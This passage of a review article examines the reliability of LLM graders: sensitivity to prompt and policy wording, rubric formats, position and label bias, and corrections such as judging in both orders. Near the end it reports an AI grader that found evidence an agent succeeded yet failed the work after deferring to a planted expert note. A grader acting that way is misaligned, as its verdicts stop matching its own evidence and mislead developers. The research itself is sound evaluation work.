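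Subasic and colleagues also compared each wording's scores with human ratings on three datasets. The usual prompt was never the best of the five, but its correlation with the human ratings was at most 0.02 below the best one. The best wording varied between datasets, so developers can't expect to find one that always works best. The effect of wording on model rankings depended on the task. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third out of four models on reading-comprehension questions, while the ranking never changed in one of the dialogue tasks.

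*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) has the strictest check that a reworded instruction still asks the same thing. Its graders read a record of an AI agent's actions and decided whether the actions were safe under a written policy. Three annotators compared each reworded policy with the original on six points, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk that counts as a violation. They accepted a rewording only if all three agreed that none of the six points had changed.

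Even so, for three of the four inexpensive graders, rewording changed more verdicts than rerunning did, by 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points. The difference was 9.1 points for DeepSeek V3.2 when the policy's exceptions were moved into a section at the front, and 10.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash when only the sentence structure changed. The fourth grader, GPT-5.4-mini, changed its verdict on 7% to 9% of cases after a rewording, but also on 6.8% of reruns, so most of its apparent sensitivity was noise. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6 Sol changed no more verdicts after rewording than on reruns.

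Rewording a policy sometimes improves a grader's verdict. In one example from Weng and colleagues, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The grader labeled the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy, but safe after the exceptions were moved to the front.

The effects in these studies tend to be smaller where the wordings are closer in meaning. Zhang's prompts, which nobody independently checked for equivalence, produced swings of more than 20 points. Rewording the carefully checked policies changed verdicts by less than half as much, and JudgeSense's short, nearly identical instructions reduced agreement by 3 to 6 points when only two answers were possible. The studies also differ in their graders and measures, but some of the largest reported effects probably come from prompts that set slightly different standards.

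### Instructions to be strict or harsh

Weng and colleagues also wrote strict and lenient versions of the policy, which should lead to different verdicts. The strict version used "must not" and counted any violation, while the lenient one used "should avoid" and counted only clear and significant violations. Moving from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the grader. Across the five graders, 515 of the 516 changes were in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe.

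The graders that Weng and colleagues tested responded far more to the content of the policy than to its wording. DeepSeek V3.2 changed 70.5% of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient, but rewording added only 3.5 points to its rerun rate. For Gemini 3 Flash, the grader most easily swayed by rewording, the figures were 35% and 7.6 points. The sensitivity to rewording is a real fault, but these results contradict the paper's conclusion that graders react about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to a real change in the standard and can't tell the two apart.

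Telling a grader to be harsh is vaguer than changing the threshold in its rules. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a post from the University of Idaho, used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B to rate explanations written by four models. The sample covered 400 items, and the grader applied nine criteria, each on a five-level scale. Overton then added three lines telling it to be a harsh but fair critic. These were the average coherence scores:

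| Writer of the explanations | Original prompt | "Harsh but fair" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 4.89 | 4.50 |
| Phi 4 | 4.87 | 4.41 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.86 | 3.63 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.84 | 4.31 |

The added lines lowered some scores more than others. GPT-OSS marked its own explanations down much more than the others, and fell from third place to last by a wide margin. Almost every explanation kept the top score for relevance.

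This case falls between a framing effect and a change of standard. The definitions of the five levels stayed the same, and the original prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, but asking for harshness also suggests that the grader should give less benefit of the doubt. Overton considers the wider spread of scores an improvement because the original ratings were so high that they hardly separated the models. That may be right, but the post has no human ratings to show whether the grader noticed real flaws or just gave lower marks. A developer who wants strictness would do better to write it into the rubric, for example "FAIL if overtime is wrong for even one shift", so that anyone can check whether the grader followed the rule.

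### Whether the sensitivity comes from scoring methods

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompts for each benchmark. Traditional scoring often compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options, or searches its response for an answer in a fixed format. These methods can mark a correct answer wrong because the model expressed it in an unexpected way.

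The difference was very large on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under traditional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model graded the responses instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. For the four open models, the average correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Human annotators largely agreed with the language model's grading, but they found that only 73% of the sampled questions were answered either correctly under all 12 prompts or incorrectly under all 12, so the wording of a question still affected some answers.

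Hua and colleagues make a good case about models that answer questions, but they leave open how sensitive graders are to rewording. They reworded the prompts for the models being tested, not the grader's instructions. Their grader also had an easy task, since it only had to decide whether a response matched a known correct answer. Weng and colleagues accept the objection and address it by using human-checked rewordings and subtracting the repeat baseline. They still find some sensitivity in several graders.

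Scoring can distort studies of graders too, because software must extract a verdict from the grader's output. JudgeSense, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement. In its relevance task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers 33% of the time in one set of prompts and 12% of the time in their reworded versions. It also declined to answer about a quarter of the calls, which concerned medical passages about COVID-19. The paper therefore doesn't treat this result as evidence about wording. In Weng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash's sensitivity to rewording rises from 7.6% to 26.6% if unreadable answers count as changed verdicts.

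Unreadable answers can't explain Zhang's results in the same way. They made up only 4.6% of the verdicts, too few to produce a 24-point swing in DeepSeek V3's harmful rate. They also occurred at similar rates under all 12 prompts, and Zhang left them out of the main analysis.

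## How rubrics, scales and reference answers shape scores

Parts of a rubric can also change while the standard stays the same. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Li, Dou and colleagues tested three such changes on graders that score one answer at a time from 1 to 5, using a rubric that describes each score. The first change lists the descriptions from 5 to 1 or in random order. The second replaces the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v). The third adds a reference answer along with its score.

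None of these changes should affect the score an answer deserves. Letter grades are the most doubtful case, because an E may suggest a failed exam in a way that 1 out of 5 doesn't.

### The order and labels of score levels

Li and colleagues ran five graders at temperature zero on four sets of answers. They measured how closely each grader's scores matched a set of trusted scores, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the answers identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. These are the correlations with human scores on the largest set, BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 answers:

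| Grader | Usual rubric | 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.575 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.531 | 0.536 | 0.514 | 0.538 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.506 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.510 |

The differences are small, and FLASK, the other set with human scores, gave similar results. On both sets, no new order or label changed a correlation with human scores by more than 0.043. The largest fall caused by a new order or label came on Vicuna Bench, a set of only 320 answers where GPT-4.1 supplied the trusted scores. Random order cut Qwen3 8B's correlation there from 0.664 to 0.514, but it raised DeepSeek V3's from 0.431 to 0.509, so it's hard to draw a general lesson from either result.

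Li and colleagues recommend departing from convention, for example by listing the top score first or using letters. Listing the top score first has modest support, since it raised the correlation with human scores in eight of ten comparisons, though never by more than 0.031. Changing the labels raised the correlation in nine of 20 comparisons and lowered it in 11, so these results give no reason to prefer new labels. Li and colleagues also warn that listing scores in random order tends to hurt every grader, but GPT-4o's correlation rose in five of its six comparisons.

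A correlation can miss a framing effect completely, because a grader that became one point harsher on every answer would still rank them in the same order. Li and colleagues therefore measured how often each grader gave each score. Order and labels made little difference to these frequencies, except for Qwen3 8B. The study has no baseline from repeating the same prompt, so noise may explain many of the smaller changes.

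### Reference answers with a score attached

Adding a scored reference answer had a larger and more regular effect. FLASK already includes a reference answer with a score of 5 for each question. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o take turns writing answers to fit the descriptions of scores 1 to 4 and checking each other's work.

When the prompt included one of these weaker reference answers, DeepSeek V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give scores close to the reference's own. This is a mistake if the reference was scored correctly. An example of a 2 can help a grader distinguish a 2 from a 3, but an excellent answer should still get a 5. A developer who adds one mediocre example to clarify the rubric could therefore pull scores towards the middle.

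References worth 5 didn't have this effect, and they generally gave the best match with human scores. They also corrected a fault in DeepSeek V3, which gave more than half of the answers the top score when it had no reference. The comparison is imperfect because the references worth 5 came with the dataset, while language models wrote the others. Still, a reference worth 5 is the safest choice for a developer who wants to include only one.

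### When the grader ignores the criterion

A grader that ignored the rubric and scored only how polished an answer sounds would look very robust in all of these tests. Reversing the meaning of a criterion exposes such a grader, because its verdict should change but doesn't.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested how reversing criteria affects grading. They used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which clinicians wrote criteria for judging answers to health questions. Two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, supplied answers to 1,000 conversations. Mistral 7B, another small model, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. Qwen 2.5 7B then graded each answer under both versions of the criteria.

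| Pair of verdicts | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Bagaria and colleagues count every pair in which the verdict doesn't reverse as a failure, but many of the "violated" pairs could be correct. Suppose a criterion requires advice to see a doctor, and the reversed version requires advice not to. An answer that never mentions doctors violates both. The hand check established that the meaning was reversed, but not that every answer must satisfy exactly one version.

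There is better evidence against the grader in the same counts. On Gemma's answers, it found one version of the criteria satisfied 13.3% of the time and the other 5.1% of the time. If the two verdicts on each answer were completely unrelated, they would differ in

0.133 × 0.949 + 0.867 × 0.051 = 17.0%

of pairs, almost exactly the 16.8% observed. For Llama's answers, the same calculation gives 32.7%, against 32.2% observed. A grader that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict more often than chance, and it would almost never have found both a criterion and its opposite satisfied. Some real sensitivity could be hidden here if thorough answers tend to satisfy more criteria of any kind, but there can't be much.

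The grader also did badly when the criterion stayed fixed and the answer changed. For each criterion, Mistral 7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The grader passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Overall, it passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so it could barely tell them apart. However, some answers may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

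These results are mainly about a weak grader. Qwen 2.5 7B is a small model from 2024, and the researchers ran it at temperature 1.0, which adds noise. The larger graders in Weng and colleagues' study changed many verdicts when the policy became more lenient, nearly always in the right direction. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu also found better performance. They damaged answers that two widely used rubric-based grading systems, one for medical questions and one for general questions, had already scored. The graders reliably caught answers whose statements had been reversed, but often failed to penalise irrelevant padding. The rubric may be the cause, since a grader that checks a list of required points has no reason to deduct marks for padding unless the list mentions it.

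Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the grader's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. They take this as a sign that a rubric's wording contains clues to the verdict. But some criteria are harder to meet than others, so a classifier could predict even a perfect grader's verdicts fairly well, which makes the reversal experiment much more informative.

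### Turning a rubric into a fixed checklist

A grader that reads a general rubric has to interpret it again for every answer. In *RULERS*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a three-stage system that interprets the rubric once and reuses the result.

First, a language model converts the rubric into a checklist, which the system then locks. For ASAP 2.0, a set of school essays scored from 1 to 6, the checklist has 20 items covering four traits: claim, evidence, organisation and language. For one item, the grader must judge whether the essay states a clear position, answering 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear). The checklist also specifies the kind of evidence each item needs.

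Next, the grader fills in the checklist and scores each trait, quoting the essay in support. Ordinary software checks that the quotations appear in the sentences or paragraphs the grader cites. Some judgments, such as overall readability, don't rest on a single quotation, so the system can mark them as less certain or send them to a person.

The last stage converts the results to the human scale. A regression fitted to as many as 200 human-scored examples combines the trait scores with other information, including the grader's confidence. It produces a provisional score *z*, and the system then assigns

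final score = *F*ₕ⁻¹(*F*ₘ(*z*)),

where *F*ₘ(*z*) is the share of provisional scores at or below *z*, and *F*ₕ⁻¹ finds the human score at the same position in the human distribution. An essay at the 80th percentile of the provisional scores gets the score at the 80th percentile of the human ones.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa but penalises larger disagreements more heavily. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and the standard rubric. The plain method asks for a single overall score, and for a fair comparison its scores were also adjusted using 200 human-scored examples.

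| Material | Plain scoring, adjusted | RULERS | RULERS without the locked checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.541 | 0.708 | 0.677 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.345 | 0.529 | 0.506 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.341 |
| Text written from data (WebNLG) | 0.561 | 0.614 | 0.548 |

RULERS does much better than plain scoring on essays, but its lead on summaries and data-based text is within the margin of error. Locking the checklist explains only a small part of the improvement on essays. Essay length might explain the rest, because it is an input to the regression for ASAP 2.0, while the plain method's adjustment used only its final score. If human markers tend to give longer essays higher scores, RULERS could agree with them more without assessing the essays any better. The paper's three ablations each remove one stage or part of one, but none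 removes length from the regression, so they don't rule this out.

To test robustness, Hong and colleagues reversed the order of the score levels or paraphrased their descriptions. They show the resulting agreement only in a chart and describe it as "relatively stable", with larger shifts for methods that use the raw rubric more directly. Some of this stability is automatic because the last stage matches the grader's scores to the human distribution. If a paraphrase made the grader harsher on every essay, this stage would remove the difference. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that another method also became more stable once they adjusted its scores.

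The paraphrases may also set slightly different standards. In the clarity example, "completely logical" becomes "flawless reasoning", which sounds a little stricter.

A locked checklist applies the same interpretation of the rubric to every essay, but that interpretation could be wrong. Hong and colleagues had the model generate five checklists independently from each rubric and found that agreement with human scores varied little for essays and somewhat more for the other material. The quality of the scores therefore did not depend heavily on which checklist the model wrote.

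### Exams with an official answer

In Lin's study of exam grading, the answer explained 95.6% of the variance in scores and the choice of grader explained 0.2%, which suggests that a much simpler arrangement can work. Lin had the six graders mark 12 of the 24 questions again with parts of the rubric removed. Reliability here means the share of variance in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than disagreement between graders.

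| What the grader saw | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and score levels made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well raised scores by an average of 7.4% of full marks and made the graders less consistent. Lin concludes that the official answer accounts for nearly all of these materials' effect, but the experiment never tested the criteria without it. Exam criteria often list the facts that earn marks, so they might have worked just as well alone.

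The official answer mattered most where the graders couldn't easily work it out. Scores on one mathematics question separated good answers from bad ones just as well without it, presumably because the graders could solve the problem themselves. On questions the graders could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores without it fell to about a third of its original size. The evidence is thin, because only five of the 12 questions clearly separated the six writers' answers in the first place.

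This kind of grading works when somebody has already decided what a correct answer contains and the grader only has to compare. This is true of some software tasks. The payroll grader, for example, could use a list of shifts with the correct overtime for each. Essays are different, and none of Lin's rubrics enabled the graders to separate them. Even with a 26-level rubric, the six writers' average scores differed by at most 4% of full marks. The essays may have been equally good, but Lin had no human marks to check this against.

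The 95.6% figure also depends on how much the answers differ. On six questions with no published rubric, reliability was only 0.466, although the graders disagreed about as much as they did on the questions with detailed rubrics. They gave all six writers similar marks, so the same disagreement made up a larger share of the variance. Each grader's average score differed from the group's average by no more than 1.2% of full marks. This is more useful than the reliability figure because it shows directly that the choice of grader hardly mattered.

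### Effects on real marks

Rubrics and other parts of the prompt seem to matter more for university essays, where no single answer is correct. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, compared three graders with human markers on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. The graders were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each marked every essay under 27 prompts, which combined three options for each of three parts:

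- no criteria, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric;
- no information about typical marks, the usual distribution of marks, or the distribution plus a warning that language models tend to avoid extreme marks;
- an instruction to give a mark directly, to assess several qualities first, or to choose a grade band before choosing a mark.

These options give the grader different information, so most of the differences aren't pure framing effects, but they show how much a developer's choices can matter. The figures below are root-mean-square errors, which measure the typical error in marks out of 100 and give extra weight to large errors.

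| University | Best combination | Worst combination | Giving every essay the average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

The worst combinations were less accurate than giving every essay the same mark, and the best were only slightly more accurate. The best and worst results at each university come from different models, so the gaps of 3.8 to 5.1 marks, which Corsi and colleagues present as the effect of good and bad prompts, also include differences between graders. As the researchers acknowledge, the gaps are probably also too large because they picked the extremes from many combinations using only about 50 essays per university. They haven't yet tested their choices on the other 611 essays in the collection.

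The part of the prompt that most affected grading error depended on the model. The amount of detail in the criteria explained 57% of the variation in Gemini's error across prompts (plausibly anywhere from 29% to 78%), but had no significant effect for GPT or Claude. Their errors depended more on how the prompt told them to arrive at a mark. Even for Gemini, more detail wasn't always better, since its best prompt at University C contained no criteria.

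The parts of the prompt explained at most 2% of the variation in the marks of individual essays, but even an effect that small could matter to students. The human marks had a standard deviation of about ten. With that spread, two prompts whose marks always differed by three points would account for only about 2% of the total variance. Yet an essay that got 71 under one prompt would get 68 under the other, which in Britain is the difference between first-class and upper-second-class work.

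The number of labels matters even for short factual answers, which should be easier to grade. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had Qwen 2.5 72B grade answers to science questions using a reference answer and a rubric. It matched the human label 76% of the time when choosing between "correct" and "incorrect", but 57% with five labels, which included "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant". More labels make agreement by chance less likely, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34.

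When the grader chooses among five labels, random variation between runs explains little of its disagreement with human markers. Deng and colleagues ran the grader ten times on each answer, and even where all ten runs agreed, the label matched the human one only 64% of the time. The grader was usually more lenient than the human markers, often accepting partially correct answers as correct and giving partial credit to irrelevant ones. Merging the labels would hide some of these errors, as it does with coherence ratings, but a teacher who wants to award partial credit needs the distinctions that the grader gets wrong.

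## The order and labels of the answers being compared

A prompt for comparing two answers has to put one first and label them, usually "A" and "B". Neither the order nor the labels should affect the verdict. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its position in the prompt. The usual test is to swap the answers and check whether the grader still picks the same one. A grader that picks "A" both times is inconsistent, because "A" refers to a different answer after the swap.

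Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran this test on 15 graders and collected more than 150,000 verdicts. The answers came from about 40 models and covered 22 kinds of task, eight from MT-Bench and 14 from DevBench, a software-development benchmark. One answer in every pair came from a fixed baseline, an older open model for MT-Bench and a human for DevBench.

### Measuring position bias

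Shi and colleagues use three measures:

- **Repetition stability** is the share of runs that give the most common verdict when the identical prompt is run several times, averaged over prompts.
- **Position consistency** is the share of pairs on which the grader prefers the same answer, or declares a tie, in both orders.
- **Preference fairness** gives the direction of the inconsistent verdicts, from −1 (always for the first answer) to 1 (always for the second).

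The published formula for preference fairness has several steps, but for two answers it simplifies to

preference fairness = (*s* − *f*) / *n*,

where *f* is the number of pairs on which the grader favoured whichever answer came first, *s* is the number on which it favoured whichever came second, and *n* is the number of all pairs.

Suppose a grader compares models X and Y on 100 questions, in both orders. It picks the same model both times on 70 questions, 35 for each model. It picks whichever answer came first on 24 questions and whichever came second on six. Position consistency is 0.70 and preference fairness is (6 − 24) / 100 = −0.18. If each of the 30 conflicts were equally likely to favor the first or second answer, a split as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 tests.

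| Wins for X | X always first | Y always first |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent verdicts | 35 | 35 |
| Pairs that go to the first answer | 24 | 0 |
| Pairs that go to the second answer | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 41 |

A developer who used only one order would report a 59–41 win for whichever model came first, even though the models are equally good. Rerunning the same prompts would seem to confirm the result.

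### What Shi and colleagues found

The table shows five of the graders. Negative fairness scores mean a lean towards the first answer.

| Grader | Stability (MT-Bench) | Consistency (MT-Bench) | Fairness (MT-Bench) | Consistency (DevBench) | Fairness (DevBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
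| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The direction of the bias depended on the task as well as the grader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no position bias on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second answer on DevBench, so a developer can't measure a grader's position bias on one kind of task and assume it holds for another.

Shi and colleagues conclude from the high stability scores that position bias isn't random variation. This is mostly right, but noise accounts for more of the inconsistency than the scores suggest. They ran each prompt three times with two options, so the chance that two runs disagree is twice the gap between the stability score and a perfect score. For GPT-4 on MT-Bench, that chance is about 6%, a third of the 18% rate at which verdicts changed after the answers were swapped.

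Four of the graders also chose the best of three answers, shown in three orders so that each answer appeared once in each position. GPT-4o picked the same winner in all three orders on 68% of the lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 67%, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 55% and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 34%. Some drop from the pairwise figures is expected because, ties aside, a grader choosing at random would be consistent half the time with two answers but only one time in nine with three. The format of the request also matters. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), asking directly for a ranked list produced the most position bias of the list methods tested.

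### Why close pairs are the most affected

Shi and colleagues found that graders were less consistent when the two answers were closer in quality. A simple model explains why. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, describe a grader with two numbers: θ, how strongly it prefers X to Y on the merits, and β, how strongly it prefers whatever comes first. The log-odds that it picks X rather than Y are

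2θ + 2β when X is first, and 2θ − 2β when Y is first.

If the position bias is β = 0.5 and X is much better (θ = 2), the grader picks X at least 95% of the time in either order. If X is only slightly better (θ = 0.2), the grader picks it 80% of the time when X is first and 35% when X is second. The bias is equally strong in both cases, but it reverses the usual verdict only when the answers are close in quality.

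Shi and colleagues' evidence for the pattern is partly circular. They measured the quality gap by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, and they counted every inconsistent pair as a tie. A grader that gave inconsistent verdicts on every pair would therefore show no quality gap, however much the answers differed in quality. A 90% win rate would require at least 80% of the verdicts to be consistent. Tests that use nearly identical answers avoid this problem, and some cover recent models.

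### Whether the bias has shrunk

On ordinary pairs, the best graders of early 2026 are much more consistent than older ones. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 17 graders on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items labelled for objective correctness. These are the shares of verdicts that changed after a swap:

| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
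|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

These rates are not directly comparable with the older ones from Shi and colleagues. Norman and colleagues used temperature zero and allowed ties, while Shi and colleagues used temperature 1 and forced a choice on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in both studies, changed its MT-Bench verdicts 20% of the time in the earlier study but 7.7% in the later one. Comparing models within the new table is fairer. There, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdicts less than half as often as Llama on MT-Bench and less than a tenth as often on JudgeBench. GPT-5.4 changed its verdicts less often than Llama on JudgeBench but not on MT-Bench.

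Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict when Norman and colleagues reran the same prompt, but it did change some verdicts when the answers were swapped, so consistency across reruns doesn't rule out position bias. They also report how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%, but this figure is harder to trust. Without ties, it can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped. In the worked example, it is nine points, and 30% of verdicts change. Qwen's figure is 19 points, about as large as its share of changed verdicts, so ties or some detail of the calculation is probably inflating it.

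Recent graders do far worse when the answers are nearly the same. LechMazur (2026) had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. Among pairs with decisive verdicts, the median model changed its choice when the order was swapped in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. Random noise in judging the content can't explain the 66% rate. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) shows that if a grader picks X with probability *p* regardless of order, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%.

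Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *LLMAdBench* with answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Even the most stable of eight leading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reversed about a quarter of their decisions. Their test also counted a change between a tie and a preference as a reversal, which raises the rate somewhat.

Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so their figures may make some graders look worse than they would in use. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models in reasoning mode were less affected by order and by every other bias tested. Reasoning doesn't remove bias entirely, though, since GPT-5.4 still showed it in LechMazur's test with reasoning set to "high".

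There is still no general rule for whether models favor the first or second answer. The models LechMazur tested picked the first story 63% of the time on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second answer when Zhang and colleagues had it compare news summaries. In 794 of its 908 conflicting pairs of verdicts, it chose the summary shown second both times, and in one pair it chose the summary shown first both times. Leaving out ties, its odds of choosing the second of two equally good summaries were about 110 to 1 in the fitted statistical model, compared with only about 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

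### First place or the letter A

Swapping two answers usually changes their letters as well as their places, so an ordinary swap test can't distinguish a preference for the first answer from a preference for the letter "A". A researcher has to vary position and label independently, for example by printing the answer labelled "B" first in half of the prompts. A grader that favours the first position will keep choosing the first answer, while one that favours the label will keep choosing "A". Huang's study of yes/no bias separated word and position in a similar way.

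Most of the evidence on letter labels comes from multiple-choice questions. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which an option's letter mattered more than its position, and another in which 43 models favoured "A" even when the order of the options was random. It also describes the direction of option bias as disputed. Choosing between two long answers is a different task, so these findings may not apply to graders.

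In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports on tests by the Collective Intelligence Project in which eight models chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. Small changes to the labels or the wording could shift that figure by five to ten percentage points. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the bias by four to seven points, which suggests that the letters caused perhaps half of it and that position caused much of the rest. This breakdown is rough because the post doesn't give the number of trials or any margins of error. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

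Developers can also use a method called PriDe if they can see the probabilities a model assigns to each letter, though commercial services rarely expose these. As *SCOPE* (2025) describes it, the method uses 5% of the data to estimate how much the model favours each letter, then corrects for that preference in the rest.

### Judging in both orders

The easiest remedy, telling the grader to ignore the order, can make the bias worse. In one of Padolsey's set-ups, an instruction to "avoid any position biases" increased the preference for the second option by more than five points.

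The standard correction is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. In the *BayesJudge* model, the average of 2θ + 2β and 2θ − 2β is 2θ, so the preference for the first answer cancels. A preference for the letter "A" also cancels, as long as "A" always labels the first answer. In the worked example, X's 59 and 41 wins average to the correct 50. The cancellation is exact only if the bias is equally strong in both orders.

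This doubles the cost of grading. Lists are more expensive, since three answers need three prompts to put each answer in each place once, and six to cover every order. There are some ways to save money:

- Choosing the order of each pair at random costs nothing extra and removes the bias from the average, but not from individual verdicts. In the worked example, 30 of the 100 verdicts would still depend on the draw. Norman and colleagues used this method for the benchmark RewardBench, because its standard software puts the better answer first every time, as Bellibatlu and colleagues' withdrawn benchmark did.
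- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends swapping only a sample of the closest pairs to check whether there is a problem.
- *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) predicts from a model's internal activity, while it judges the first order, whether a swap would change its verdict. The predictions beat simpler methods for all four graders tested, but this needs access to the model's internals.

Many developers declare a tie when the verdicts from the two orders conflict. This is cautious, but it gives the same label to a grader that considers the answers equal and one that picked the first answer twice, so the final labels don't show whether the answers were close or the grader was biased, or in which direction. In *WARP* (2026), which used this rule, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 46% of comparisons. When the five graders in that study did prefer one answer, they agreed on which one 85% to 100%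 of the time, so the verdicts that remain under this rule are reliable, but there may be few of them.

The rule also discards real preferences. Suppose a grader picks X 95% of the time when X is first and 40% of the time when X is second. It prefers X overall, but judging once in each order will most likely produce a conflict, which the rule records as a tie. Several runs in each order would reveal the preference. Similarly, if a grader picks X in one order and declares a tie in the other, averaging gives X three-quarters of a point, while the tie rule gives it half.

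A statistical model can keep this information by estimating the order effect from all the verdicts together. Ai and colleagues give each option a strength *v* and set the odds that the first beats the second at

(*v*₁ / *v*₂) × *e*^δ,

where δ is the advantage of coming first. They also include a term for ties. *DIAL* (2026) takes a similar approach when it combines several graders with a small number of human comparisons. In *BayesJudge*, the result for each pair is a set of probabilities for X, Y and a tie. Its predictions of human verdicts on MT-Bench were 71.3% accurate, against 67.2% for the best alternative, but this works out to only about five more correct predictions out of 122. These models also assume that a grader's order effect is the same for every pair, which is doubtful given how much the direction varied between tasks in Shi and colleagues' study.

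### Wording that moves with the answer

Judging in both orders can't remove a bias attached to the answer itself. Suppose a prompt calls X "the improved version" and Y "the baseline", and these names add λ to the log-odds of choosing X. The log-odds become 2θ + 2β + λ with X first and 2θ − 2β + λ with Y first. Their average is 2θ + λ, which removes the order effect but keeps the full effect of the names.

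Strong wording of this kind can make the grader look better on the swap test, because when λ is large, the grader picks X in both orders and gets a perfect position consistency score. A developer comparing an old prompt with a new one could easily make this mistake, since "baseline" and "improved" are natural names for the two sets of answers.

If a developer shows the grader each pair in both orders, always calling the first answer "the baseline" would cancel out the effect of the names, but the description would be false in half of the prompts. Neutral names are better. A developer can measure the effect of the names by swapping them while keeping the answers and their order fixed.

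## Expert opinions and earlier verdicts placed in the prompt

Calling an answer "the improved version" hints that it should win. A reviewer's note or a label from an earlier screening goes further by giving the grader someone else's verdict. Brown and colleagues tested what happens when that verdict is wrong and the grader can discover the error.

The graders assessed work done by AI agents. Each grader had the full record of the agent's actions, along with tools for running code, querying databases and opening the agent's files. In one task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without a note in the prompt, the grader counted the new rows, checked several of them and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. When the prompt included a note claiming that a domain expert had verified the agent's failure, the grader made similar checks and again found strong evidence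 of success, but it wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and failed the work.

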